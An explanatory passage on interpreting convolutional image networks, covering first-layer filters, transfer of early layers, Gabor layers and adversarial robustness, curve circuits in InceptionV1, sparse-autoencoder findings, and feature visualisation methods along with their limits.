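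InceptionV1's filters may be messy because the training signal was weak by the time it reached the first layer. Training computes gradients from the output backwards, and each layer can shrink them. If each of 20 layers passed back 80% of the signal, the first layer would receive about 1% of it. InceptionV1 also dates from before the spread of batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, which make deep networks much easier to train. But we can't tell from the finished filters how large the gradients were, so this remains a guess. Despite its messy filters, InceptionV1 was considerably more accurate than AlexNet.

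The rule of thumb works less well for medical images. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. A standard network, ResNet-50, reached an AUROC of 96.4%, and a small network with an eleventh of the parameters reached 95.7%. The small network had 7 × 7 filters, which are large enough to show stripes, but it learned no visible Gabor filters. When Raghu and colleagues started it from weights trained on ImageNet, further training erased some of its Gabor filters.

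*Critical Assessment of Transfer Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (Karimi, Warfield and Gholipour, 2020) reports that the filters of networks that outline organs in 3D scans still looked random after training, yet the networks were accurate. One trained on only 15 CT scans outlined livers with a Dice score of 0.97, where 1 means perfect overlap with the expert's outline. So messy filters don't prove that anything is wrong, though they are a good reason to check the code and the training settings.

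People who build small networks for a single job still inspect the first layer, though recent papers show its activations more often than its weights. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) displays activation maps for 16 filters in each of eight layers and reports that none of the 128 filters was uniformly inactive. *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C* (2026) uses the same layout for a network that recognises plant diseases. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) shows the patterns that strongly activate selected filters, including some in the first layer.

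Activation maps are readable even when the filters are only 3 × 3, but they depend on the image. A filter that is inactive on one leaf may respond strongly to another, so maps from a single image are a weak test for dead filters.

### Copying early layers into a new network

If most first layers look alike, it should be possible to train one once and reuse it. Yosinski and colleagues tested this for every layer of a network similar to AlexNet:

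1. Split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each.
2. Train one network on each half.
3. Copy the first *n* layers of network A into a new network and freeze them. Give the other layers random weights.
4. Train those other layers on B, and compare the result with network B, which got 62.5% of its validation photographs right.

As a control, they also copied layers from network B itself and retrained the rest on B. If this lowers accuracy, the cause can't be a change of task.

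The first two layers transferred from A to B almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly with three copied layers and more with four to seven. The control showed that the drop had two causes. Copying up to the fourth or fifth layer lowered accuracy even when the task stayed the same, because neurons in neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and the retrained layers did not fit the frozen ones as well. With six or seven copied layers, the control's accuracy recovered almost completely, so most of the remaining loss came from features that were too specific to A.

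The loss was also larger when the tasks differed more. With nearly all layers copied, it was about 8 percentage points for random halves, but 25 points when one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones.

When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers keep learning instead of freezing them, the new networks scored an average of 1.6 points higher than network B. The pictures gave some reason to expect that the first layer would transfer, but no reason to expect that the second would transfer equally well.

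Later work found that copying only the first layer often improves accuracy just slightly. Raghu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 5,000 retinal photographs. Its AUROC was 92.2% when all layers started from random weights, 92.9% when the first layer was copied from a network trained on ImageNet, and 94.6% when all layers were copied. With the full set of about 250,000 photographs, copying every layer added only 0.3 points.

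Copying did speed up training, and copying the first layer gave the largest gain of any single step. But some of the speed-up did not depend on what the filters looked like, since networks with random weights also learned much faster if the weights in each layer had the same mean and variance as in the ImageNet network.

Another argument for reuse is that copied first layers barely change in further training. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Deep Transfer Learning for Medical Images* (2017) counted the filters whose weights changed by at least 40% when a network similar to AlexNet learned a medical task. There were none in the first layer, 5 in the second and 125 in the third. This lack of change is poor evidence that the first layer's filters suit the new task, because Raghu and colleagues found that ResNet-50's first layer also stays close to its initial weights when those are random.

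*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) reports that retraining only a network's early layers can adapt it to corrupted images better than retraining all of its layers. This makes sense because corruption changes the pixels but not which later features make up a dog or a car.

### Designing the filters by hand

Since Gabor functions describe many first-layer filters well, a designer could also write the filters directly instead of copying them. Raghu and colleagues started their networks with artificial Gabor filters, which worked as well as a copied first layer. Pearce, Foong and Brintrup (2020), in *Structured Weight Priors for Convolutional Neural Networks*, started networks of one to three layers with Gabor filters and specially chosen last-layer weights. This combination gave small but consistent gains in training speed and accuracy.

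Designed filters can even work throughout a network. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, each 7 × 7 filter looks at only one channel, and a separate step then mixes the channels. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) replaced the learned filters of a reduced ConvNeXt with eight designed ones, mostly blurs and simple edge detectors, and lost very little accuracy on ImageNet.

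This need not conflict with Yosinski and colleagues' finding that deeper layers are specific to their task, because a deep AlexNet filter also mixes channels. With the eight designed filters, separate weights do the mixing, and the network still learns those. They far outnumber the filter weights. In a layer with 768 channels, the 7 × 7 filters have 37,632 weights, while a single mixing step from 768 channels to 768 has 589,824.

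Some researchers hoped that Gabor filters would also protect networks against adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that make a network give the wrong answer. A standard attack repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the network's loss, but may change each colour value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The table shows results from *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* for VGG-16 with ordinary early layers and with Gabor layers.

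| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Gabor | Under attack, ordinary | Under attack, Gabor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 91.4% | 23.6% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.5% | 64.5% | 18.5% | 25.8% |
| ImageNet | 71.2% | 68.9% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

The Gabor layers seem to help on the two sets of small images, though not on ImageNet, but I doubt the attack was strong enough to show even that. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, note that most convolutional networks score 0% at this strength, so an ordinary VGG-16 shouldn't have kept 23.6%. On ImageNet, the ordinary network even did slightly better when the limit was 16 instead of 8. A perfect attack could never produce that result, because every change allowed at 8 is also allowed at 16. Gabor layers may therefore make this attack less effective without making the network much more robust.

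Su and Kempe tested another Gabor first layer, whose fixed filters follow measurements from the visual cortex of macaques. Earlier work had reported that it was about as robust as adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. But that work had used attacks one-sixteenth as strong as the standard. Su and Kempe put the layer in front of a small network for CIFAR-10 and ran several attacks at standard strength:

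| Network | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under the most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor filters only | 64.4% | 0% |
| Gabor filters with noise modelled on neurons | 58.7% | 9.5% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 26.2% |

Guessing would get 10% right. The filters on their own gave no protection, and adding noise helped only a little.

A result on handwritten digits also suggests that a network's robustness doesn't come from stripes. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* describes a penalty that favours narrower Gabor functions. On MNIST, the penalty shrank every filter to a single dot, which just copies one pixel. Accuracy under a mild attack was 80.0% for the ordinary network, 80.6% with Gabor filters and 88.4% with the dots.

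### A normal first layer says little about the whole network

A picture of the first layer cannot show that a network's answers are accurate, unbiased or safe, because the answers can change while the picture stays the same. If you swapped the final-layer weights for "traffic light" and "street sign" in a trained AlexNet, it would call nearly all the traffic lights it used to recognise street signs, but the picture of its first layer would be exactly the same. Even a network trained on random labels learns roughly the usual mix of frequencies in its first layer.

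The picture can also mislead us about the filter itself. Suppose the 3 × 3 edge filter from earlier, with −1 on the left and 1 on the right, has the same weights for red, green and blue. Its picture is a grey vertical edge. But if a patch is pure red on the left and pure green on the right, the red channel contributes −3 and the green channel contributes 3, so the total is zero, the same as for a blank wall.

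*Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* proves that no single first-layer neuron can reliably tell edges of any colour from random noise. In a trained VGG-16, the best first-layer neurons got about 56% right on this test, where guessing gets 50%. The best third-layer neurons got between 87% and 98%, depending on the edge's angle.

This reliance on colour affects whole networks. An ordinary network lost 60.5% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the photographs were replaced by their negatives. A network whose first layer was designed to ignore the direction of a change in colour lost only 1.6%, though it was less accurate on normal photographs.

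Even analysing all the weights is not always enough to predict what a network will do with real images. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks to analyse, repair or modify. It could write its own programs and run a network up to 50 times. It solved all 448 problems whose answers followed from the weights alone, but only 514 of 742 (69%) that depended on how a network would behave on real data it had not seen. One of its mistakes was assuming that networks with similar weights would behave alike. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on a sample of the hardest problems.

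To check whether a network gets the right answer for the right reason, people usually study its predictions instead of its filters. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs and recorded how the network's output changed. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the answer to "tennis ball". The chapter on visualisation in *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes two other methods, saliency maps and Grad-CAM, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, and uses them to detect a network that gets right answers for the wrong reasons.

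## Why can the second layer not be read in the same way?

People also study predictions because the weights after the first layer are hard to turn into pictures. AlexNet's second layer has 256 filters, each a stack of 48 grids, one for each first-layer filter on the same GPU. Each grid has 5 × 5 weights, so each filter has 1,200.

Each of these grids can be drawn as easily as before, as a square of 25 grey pixels, and the whole layer needs 256 × 48 = 12,288 squares. The squares are harder to interpret because these weights multiply activations instead of colours. A bright pixel in the top left corner might mean that the neuron responds when first-layer filter 17 is active there, but a viewer can't tell what pattern that is without knowing what filter 17 detects.

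A screen also has only three colours to mix, too few to show a stack of 48. *Visualizing Weights* uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to approximate the stack as a mixture of three patterns, which it shows in red, green and blue. In a deep layer of InceptionV1, this reveals tidy spatial shapes, so it is a quick check that the neurons have learned something. It doesn't show what, because each colour stands for a mixture of neurons that nobody has yet identified.

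### Without ReLU, two layers would make one picture

Another idea is to multiply the two layers together and draw the result. If neurons only computed weighted sums, this would work perfectly:

h = W₁x + b₁

y = W₂h + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

Here x is the list of pixel values, and h and y are the outputs of the first and second layers. W₁ has one row per first-layer neuron and one column per pixel value. W₂ has one row per second-layer neuron and one column per first-layer neuron. Their product, W₂W₁, has one row per second-layer neuron and one column per pixel value, so each row could be drawn as a picture.

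For AlexNet, this would mean overlaying 1,200 copies of first-layer filters. Each second-layer weight would set the strength of one copy, and the weight's place in the 5 × 5 grid would set the copy's position, in steps of four pixels. The result would be a 27 × 27 pixel colour picture. The same procedure would work for any number of layers, so extra layers would add nothing. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a textbook chapter, leaves the proof as an exercise.

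ReLU prevents this. Take a row of three pixels and two first-layer neurons, one with weights (−1, 0, 1) and the other with the negative version, (1, 0, −1). A second-layer neuron adds their outputs, so both of its weights are 1. The product of the layers is

W₂W₁ = 1 · (−1, 0, 1) + 1 · (1, 0, −1) = (0, 0, 0)

which is a blank picture. It suggests that the neuron ignores the image, but with ReLU the neuron detects edges:

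| Pixels | First neuron, after ReLU | Negative version, after ReLU | Total with ReLU | Total without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out the biases, the two layers together turn a patch x into

y = W₂ D(x) W₁ x

where D(x) is a table with a 1 on its diagonal for each first-layer neuron whose sum is positive and zeros everywhere else. In the example, the combined filter is (−1, 0, 1) for a dark-to-bright edge and (1, 0, −1) for a bright-to-dark one. So a second-layer neuron does have a picture for each patch, but the picture depends on the patch. The course notes *Neural Networks* explain the value of depth in the same way: ReLU gives each region of the input space its own linear transformation, and further layers combine these into more complex arrangements.

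A second-layer neuron in AlexNet has 1,200 inputs. If each can be on or off, there are up to 2¹²⁰⁰ possible pictures, a number with 362 digits. Photographs will produce only a minute fraction of them, and many will look alike, but no single picture describes the neuron. (AlexNet also has a max-pooling step between these layers, which makes the picture depend on the patch in yet another way.)

Some nonlinear functions are easier to read than ReLU. Pearce and Dooms (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied layers that multiply two weighted sums instead of applying a function to each sum. If both sums use the weights (−1, 0, 1), the output is (x₃ − x₁)², which also detects edges in either direction. The output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, so its weights fit in one table with a row and a column for every input. Splitting that table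 into its main patterns (its eigenvectors) gives back the edge filter. Pearce and Dooms used this method to find interpretable patterns in image classifiers, and identified small circuits in a language model from its weights alone. They report that bilinear layers perform competitively, but their method doesn't help with reading a network that already uses ReLU.

### Labelling the inputs first

For networks with ReLU, researchers have made progress by working forwards from the pixels. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides from 2020, explains that reading the weights of any layer after the first requires understanding the neurons they connect. The procedure is roughly this:

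1. Work out what each first-layer neuron detects and label it, for example "vertical edge, dark to bright".
2. Choose a second-layer neuron and find the inputs with the largest weights.
3. Draw the grid of weights for each of those inputs next to the input's label.
4. Use the grids to work out what the second-layer neuron detects, check this against images, and move on to the next layer.

A neuron's label is often a small generated image that strongly activates it. Olah and others at OpenAI applied this approach to the first five layers of InceptionV1, which contain 1,056 neurons.

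### From edges to curves

InceptionV1's second layer is unusually easy to read because its filters are only one position wide, so each neuron has 64 weights, one for each first-layer neuron. One family of these neurons, the complex Gabor detectors, responds to edges at a particular angle, largely regardless of their exact position or which side is dark. These detectors have strong positive weights on several Gabor filters with similar orientations, including pairs that are negatives of each other.

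Adding a filter and its negative removes the distinction between light and dark, as in the three-pixel example. Adding filters with different phases removes most of the dependence on position. Suppose a neuron adds the outputs of four Gabor filters whose phases are a quarter of a cycle apart. If matching stripes shift sideways by a phase φ, the total is proportional to

ReLU(cos φ) + ReLU(sin φ) + ReLU(−cos φ) + ReLU(−sin φ) = |cos φ| + |sin φ|

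This stays between 1 and 1.41, while the output of any one filter varies between 0 and 1. Neuroscientists had already found cells with this kind of tolerance in the visual cortex and named them complex cells.

The third layer has 3 × 3 filters, so its neurons can detect particular arrangements of edges. About a quarter of its 192 neurons detect lines. Others detect tiny curves by combining short edges at different angles. Some detect corners, and one detects very small circles. None of these detectors is very strict. For example, a line detector responds somewhat to a small curve that touches the line.

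In the fourth layer, a neuron that detects small circles gets its strongest inputs from the third layer's circle detector and from detectors of tiny curves. Other neurons combine lines to detect triangles. But later layers seem to use these triangle detectors mostly as general detectors of multiple edges, so the shape that activates a neuron most can be a poor guide to what the neuron is for.

The fifth layer contains detectors for larger curves, with a radius of about 60 pixels. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows how these detectors use the smaller curves. The weights from a small-curve neuron to a large-curve neuron with the same orientation form a 5 × 5 grid, and the positive weights trace out the larger curve. A small piece of curve at any point along that path therefore excites the large-curve neuron. Small curves that bend the opposite way inhibit it.

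The team tested this explanation by building curve detectors without any training. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that these artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones did, over a range of sizes and angles. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, because a serious mistake in the explanation would probably have produced neurons that don't detect curves. However, the real neurons also have many small weights that the explanation leaves out, and Olah and colleagues did not know what those weights do.

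### Detecting greyscale, texture and boundaries

The fourth layer also has black-and-white detectors, which respond to the absence of colour. Almost all of their large weights are negative and come from neurons that detect colours. Roughly, they compute NOT (colour A OR colour B OR …). With only two colour inputs, a and b, and a bias of 1, such a neuron would be

ReLU(1 − a − b)

This gives 1 for a grey patch, where both inputs are zero, and 0 if either input reaches 1. The neurons can help identify greyscale photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet classes than in others.

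High-low frequency detectors are less intuitive, and the researchers did not expect to find them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in the fourth layer that respond to a fine pattern on one side of an image patch and a coarse or smooth one on the other. A typical example is a hummingbird's head feathers in focus against a blurred background. To check this, the researchers generated images with a fine pattern next to a coarse one and rotated them. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered all angles.

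The weights show that these neurons' strongest inputs from the third layer fall into two groups, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures, and every detector uses the same two groups. If fine texture excites a neuron on the left and inhibits it on the right, coarse texture does the reverse. Detectors for different angles differ only in where these areas are. The researchers found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always about 30% of the way through the network.

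A sudden change in texture often marks the edge of an object. Of the 20 fifth-layer neurons with the strongest connections to the high-low frequency detectors, eight help detect boundaries. One of these, neuron 345, responds to vertical boundaries. It combines changes in texture with edges, colour contrast and the ends of lines, and it responds whichever side has the finer texture.

Neuron 345 is also a real example of how multiplying layers together can mislead. Fine texture on the left excites some of its inputs and inhibits others, depending on which side each input responds to more strongly. In the multiplied weights, these effects cancel, as they did for the two edge filters in the three-pixel example. *Visualizing Weights* shows that a third-layer neuron can have a strong influence on the high-low frequency detectors that feed neuron 345 but almost no apparent influence on neuron 345.

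Multiplying the layers' weights together still helps when nothing important cancels out. For instance, fifth-layer neuron 208 has strong connections to many black-and-white detectors. The multiplied weights clarify its role by showing that colour in the centre of the patch inhibits it.

### Why every layer takes more work

The number of connections to examine grows quickly. In the table, a connection means one input paired with one neuron. From the third layer on, most connections have a whole grid of weights. (The figures for the last two layers ignore some narrow intermediate steps inside them.)

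| Layer of InceptionV1 | Neurons | Inputs to each neuron | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64 | 3 colours | 192 |
| Second | 64 | 64 neurons | 4,096 |
| Third | 192 | 64 neurons | 12,288 |
| Fourth | 256 | 192 neurons | 49,152 |
| Fifth | 480 | 256 neurons | 122,880 |

Researchers therefore usually look only at the largest weights. According to *Visualizing Weights*, nobody knows how much the smaller ones matter.

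Explaining how a neuron works also depends on the labels given to neurons in earlier layers. A researcher can find out what activates a fifth-layer neuron by showing the network images, without knowing anything about the fourth layer. But explaining how the neuron detects it requires labels for its fourth-layer inputs, and explaining those inputs requires labels for the third layer. A wrong or vague label in an early layer can therefore make several later explanations wrong or vague.

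By the fifth layer, many neurons are hard to label well because they detect something between a simple shape or texture and a recognisable object. Some seem to be partway towards detecting an animal's body part, but also respond to many other things. Neurons with several apparent meanings make the network even harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single connection between them stands for 25 relationships.

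In 2020 Olah estimated that the team understood about 80% of the neurons in InceptionV1's early layers, and about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. If "early" means the first five layers, they understood only about a quarter of the neurons in the later layers.

### The missing curve detectors

The researchers called even their families of early-layer neurons ad hoc. They suspected that some were real, but said that many others were categories of convenience or ones they had little confidence in. They had studied some neurons in enough detail to write whole articles about them, but had given many others only a few minutes. They also asked whether there was a better way to group the neurons.

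The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are among its most carefully studied neurons. *Curve Detectors* (2020) reports that together they cover all orientations, but *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) found gaps. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a few active entries from a larger learned dictionary, on five of the network's early layers. Some entries closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at angles between them, where no single neuron responded strongly. The information about these curves was spread across several neurons, so a list of what each neuron detects would miss it.

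The dictionary also helped with neurons that had been hard to label. Gorton found that one second-layer neuron, which the original researchers could not explain, contributed to entries for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. A fifth-layer neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The dictionary split it into one entry for each curve and a third for both. When Gorton trained new autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active entries, the entry for both curves became weaker and the separate ones became stronger. This suggests the combined entry was at least partly a failure of the first autoencoder, but also that the results depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

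Gorton called the work a very early report and gave examples rather than a systematic count. The fourth and fifth layers of InceptionV1 consist of parallel branches with different filter sizes, and Gorton at first searched only one branch in each. When a later autoencoder covered every branch of the fifth layer, no entry belonged entirely to the branch that had seemed to specialise in curves. The first search therefore probably missed some features. According to a follow-up on the branches, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), understanding the network on a larger scale needs more work.

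Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, one of the original researchers, argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the curve-detecting neurons and Gorton's dictionary entries are both fragments of one continuous structure. They used a dictionary whose entries are groups of directions, so that a single entry can represent a quantity that varies smoothly. One entry responded to curves at every orientation, and the activations within it traced a closed loop as a curve turned through a full circle.

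Fel and colleagues then split the loop into simple waves. Three of them explained 89% of its variation:

- 59% came from a wave that repeats every 360 degrees, and so distinguishes every orientation.
- 18% came from a wave that repeats every 180 degrees, and so is the same for curves that bend in opposite directions.
- 12% came from a wave that repeats every 120 degrees.

The 180-degree wave may explain why the original researchers found some families of curve neurons that respond equally to a curve and to the same curve upside down.

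If this is right, the curve family is real, but the number of curve detectors depends on how finely a method divides the loop. That would also explain why Gorton found the known detectors as well as new ones between them. But it doesn't make the weights easier to read, because the next layer still receives the loop as separate numbers from individual neurons.

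## Can a generated image show what a deep neuron responds to?

Researchers often label a deep neuron by looking at pictures that strongly activate it. A program can generate such a picture, trace an activation back to the pixels that caused it in a photograph, or search for the photographs that activate the neuron most. In experiments, generated images helped people predict a neuron's responses, but photographs helped them more.

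### Activation maximisation

Training changes the weights to suit the images. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, stated it as an optimisation problem:

x* = the image x that maximises a(x), where |x| = ρ

Here a(x) is the neuron's total for image x, and ρ is a fixed length. Without this limit, the program could raise the total just by raising the contrast. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used a penalty instead of a fixed length:

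x* = the image x that maximises a(x) − λ|x|²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program solves either problem by gradient ascent:

1. Start with random noise or a plain grey image.
2. Run the network and record the neuron's activation.
3. Work out how the activation, minus any penalty, would change if each pixel value rose slightly.
4. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that improves the result.
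5. Repeat for a few hundred or thousand steps.

For a first-layer neuron, a(x) is w · x + b, so the gradient of the penalised objective is w − 2λx. This is zero when x = w/(2λ), a scaled copy of the filter. Activation maximisation therefore gives the same picture as drawing the weights.

A deeper neuron can have several best images. The three-pixel neuron from the previous section, which adds the outputs of an edge filter and its negative to get |x₃ − x₁|, is an example. With λ = 0.5, a program that starts from the pixels 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 reaches −1, 0, 1, a dark-to-bright edge. Starting from 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, it reaches 1, 0, −1, a bright-to-dark edge. Each is a best image, but neither shows that the neuron detects both kinds of edge.

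Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images per neuron, in small networks trained on handwritten digits or 12 × 12 patches of natural scenes. They were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern, even in the third layer. In larger networks, one picture can be misleading. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) therefore generated several images at once and rewarded the program for making them different. A single image for one InceptionV1 neuron seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly detects fur. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. But the reward for variety can add unrelated details, such as eyes.

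### Why the image turns into noise, and how to prevent it

In a large network, even with a limit on contrast, the program usually produces an image that looks like noise but activates the neuron strongly. A colour image 224 pixels on a side contains 150,528 numbers. If changing each by one brightness level out of 255 added 0.001 to the activation, changing them all would add about 150, and a viewer would hardly notice the difference.

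Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say that these patterns seem closely related to adversarial attacks and that nobody fully understands why they form. One cause seems to be layers that move their filters several pixels at a time. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves in steps of two. Every second pixel falls under two filter positions, and the pixels in between fall under only one. If all the weights are equal, the gradient alternates between 1 and 2, and gradient ascent copies this pattern into the image.

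Researchers have several ways to suppress the noise:

- They penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. This also weakens genuine edges.
- They shift, rotate and resize the image slightly before each step. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel reverses when it moves by one pixel, so its gains tend to cancel. A picture of an ear still looks like an ear.
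- They use a second network, trained on photographs, to keep the image realistic. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but it may be unclear which details come from which network.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* combined several penalties because earlier methods had produced less recognisable images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also built the image from waves instead of pixels, and scaled the waves so that every frequency had equal energy, a form of whitening. Their program took 2,560 steps and randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and resized it by up to 5%.

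These methods make the pictures much clearer, but each adds an assumption about what images should look like. A smooth, natural-looking result therefore reflects both the neuron and the researcher's settings.

### Projecting an activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus, who used pictures of early layers to redesign AlexNet, started from a photograph instead of noise. Their method runs the network backwards from one activation:

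1. Run the network on the photograph, pick an activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
2. Undo any max-pooling. The program has recorded where the largest activation in each window was, so it puts the value back there and fills the rest of the window with zeros.
3. Replace negative values with zero.
4. Apply the filters in reverse, so that each activation adds a scaled copy of its filter to the layer below.
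5. Repeat until the pixels.

The result looks like a small piece of the photograph, with whatever contributed to the activation emphasised. For one fifth-layer neuron, the nine patches that activated it most seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. The grey-square test that Zeiler and Fergus used on predictions, described earlier, also supports the projections, because the activation dropped sharply when the square covered the area highlighted in the projection.

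Simonyan and colleagues showed that this projection is almost the same as computing the gradient of the activation. The only difference is at ReLU. The gradient passes a signal down wherever the neuron was on, while the projection passes it down wherever the signal is positive:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's sum for the photograph | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal arriving from above | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
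| Gradient passes down | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Projection passes down | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

The projection here includes neuron 2, which was off, and leaves out neuron 3, which was lowering the activation, so it does not show exactly what caused the activation.

A projection also depends on the photograph, because the recorded max-pooling positions come from it. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) points out that the method therefore does not directly show what a neuron has learned, and that it does not always work well in networks without max-pooling.

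### Showing the photographs themselves

A simpler method, already described for first-layer filters, is to display the photographs that activate a neuron most. These are always realistic, and a researcher can also include photographs that activate the neuron only moderately. But some things tend to appear together in photographs. The top photographs for a feather detector would mostly show birds, so a viewer couldn't tell whether the neuron responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky, whereas a generated image should contain only the feathers.

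This was a major argument for generating images. It implies that generated images should help people predict how a neuron will respond to new photographs, and researchers can test whether they do.

### Can people predict a neuron's response?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran this test on InceptionV1. A participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it very little. The images were photographs in some trials and generated by the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert in others. The participant then chose which of two new photographs would activate the neuron more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

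| | Participants | Correct with generated images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment | 23 | 72% | 91% |

So the generated images contained useful information, but photographs contained more. Participants in the first experiment were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any examples, they did little better than chance.

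The second experiment also found no significant difference between experts and people who knew little about these networks. Showing participants only one strongly activating image reduced accuracy to about 65% for generated images and 73% for photographs. In the first experiment, participants did only slightly better on neurons that the researchers had picked because they seemed easy to interpret than on random ones. An unlucky choice of neurons therefore does not fully explain the advantage of photographs.

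Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the question was about photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people usually want to know how a network handles natural images. I think this is fair for most uses, but it means the experiment doesn't test whether generated images are better for distinguishing a neuron that responds to feathers from one that responds to birds. The test was also deliberately easy, since the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the neuron's responses.

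### Do larger and newer networks do better?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test on nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labelled photographs, others on 400 million images. One reason to expect better results with scale was that a larger network has more neurons, so each might not need to serve several purposes.

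The researchers picked 84 random neurons or channels per network, leaving out the first convolutional layer because its filters can be read directly. For each network and type of example image, they recruited online workers until 63 had passed their attention checks, so that 30 people judged each neuron. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people and used the 76,000 that met their standards.

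When people saw photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time for all the networks, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and people scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Photographs helped people more than generated images did for every network tested with both. Generated images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were more helpful than those from an ordinary one, but photographs were still much better.

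The 80% figure makes the neurons look easier to understand than they are. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder by choosing less extreme photographs, starting with ones that still activate the neuron more than 99% of ImageNet does. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were generated images. People had learned to recognise the few images that activate the neuron most, but not how it responds to others.

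The study tested neurons one at a time, so it could have missed patterns spread across several neurons. It left out generated images for vision transformers because one step of the available method added so much noise that the search was effectively random. The networks it tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't rule out the later claim, covered in the next section, that newer architectures have far more readable neurons.

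### A network with false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a generated image can be completely wrong about what a neuron responds to. They modified InceptionV1 so that the images generated from it changed while its classifications stayed almost the same. This works because an image made by activation maximisation starts as noise and never quite looks like a photograph, so a network can distinguish it from one.

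Suppose neuron F detects feathers and neuron D detects doughnuts. The researchers train a small extra classifier, E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for generated images. They then build a new neuron:

A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a large number. If k = 100, the neuron behaves like this:

| Input | D | F | E | First part | Second part | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
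| Photograph of feathers | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generated feathers | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generated doughnut | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

On photographs, A detects feathers. When a program tries to generate an image for A, E is zero, so only the doughnut part responds and gradient ascent draws a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues replaced D with a filter containing a fixed picture, which made the program draw the Mona Lisa. When they changed the generated images for the whole last layer, InceptionV1's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E correctly distinguished photographs from generated images 99.5% of the time.

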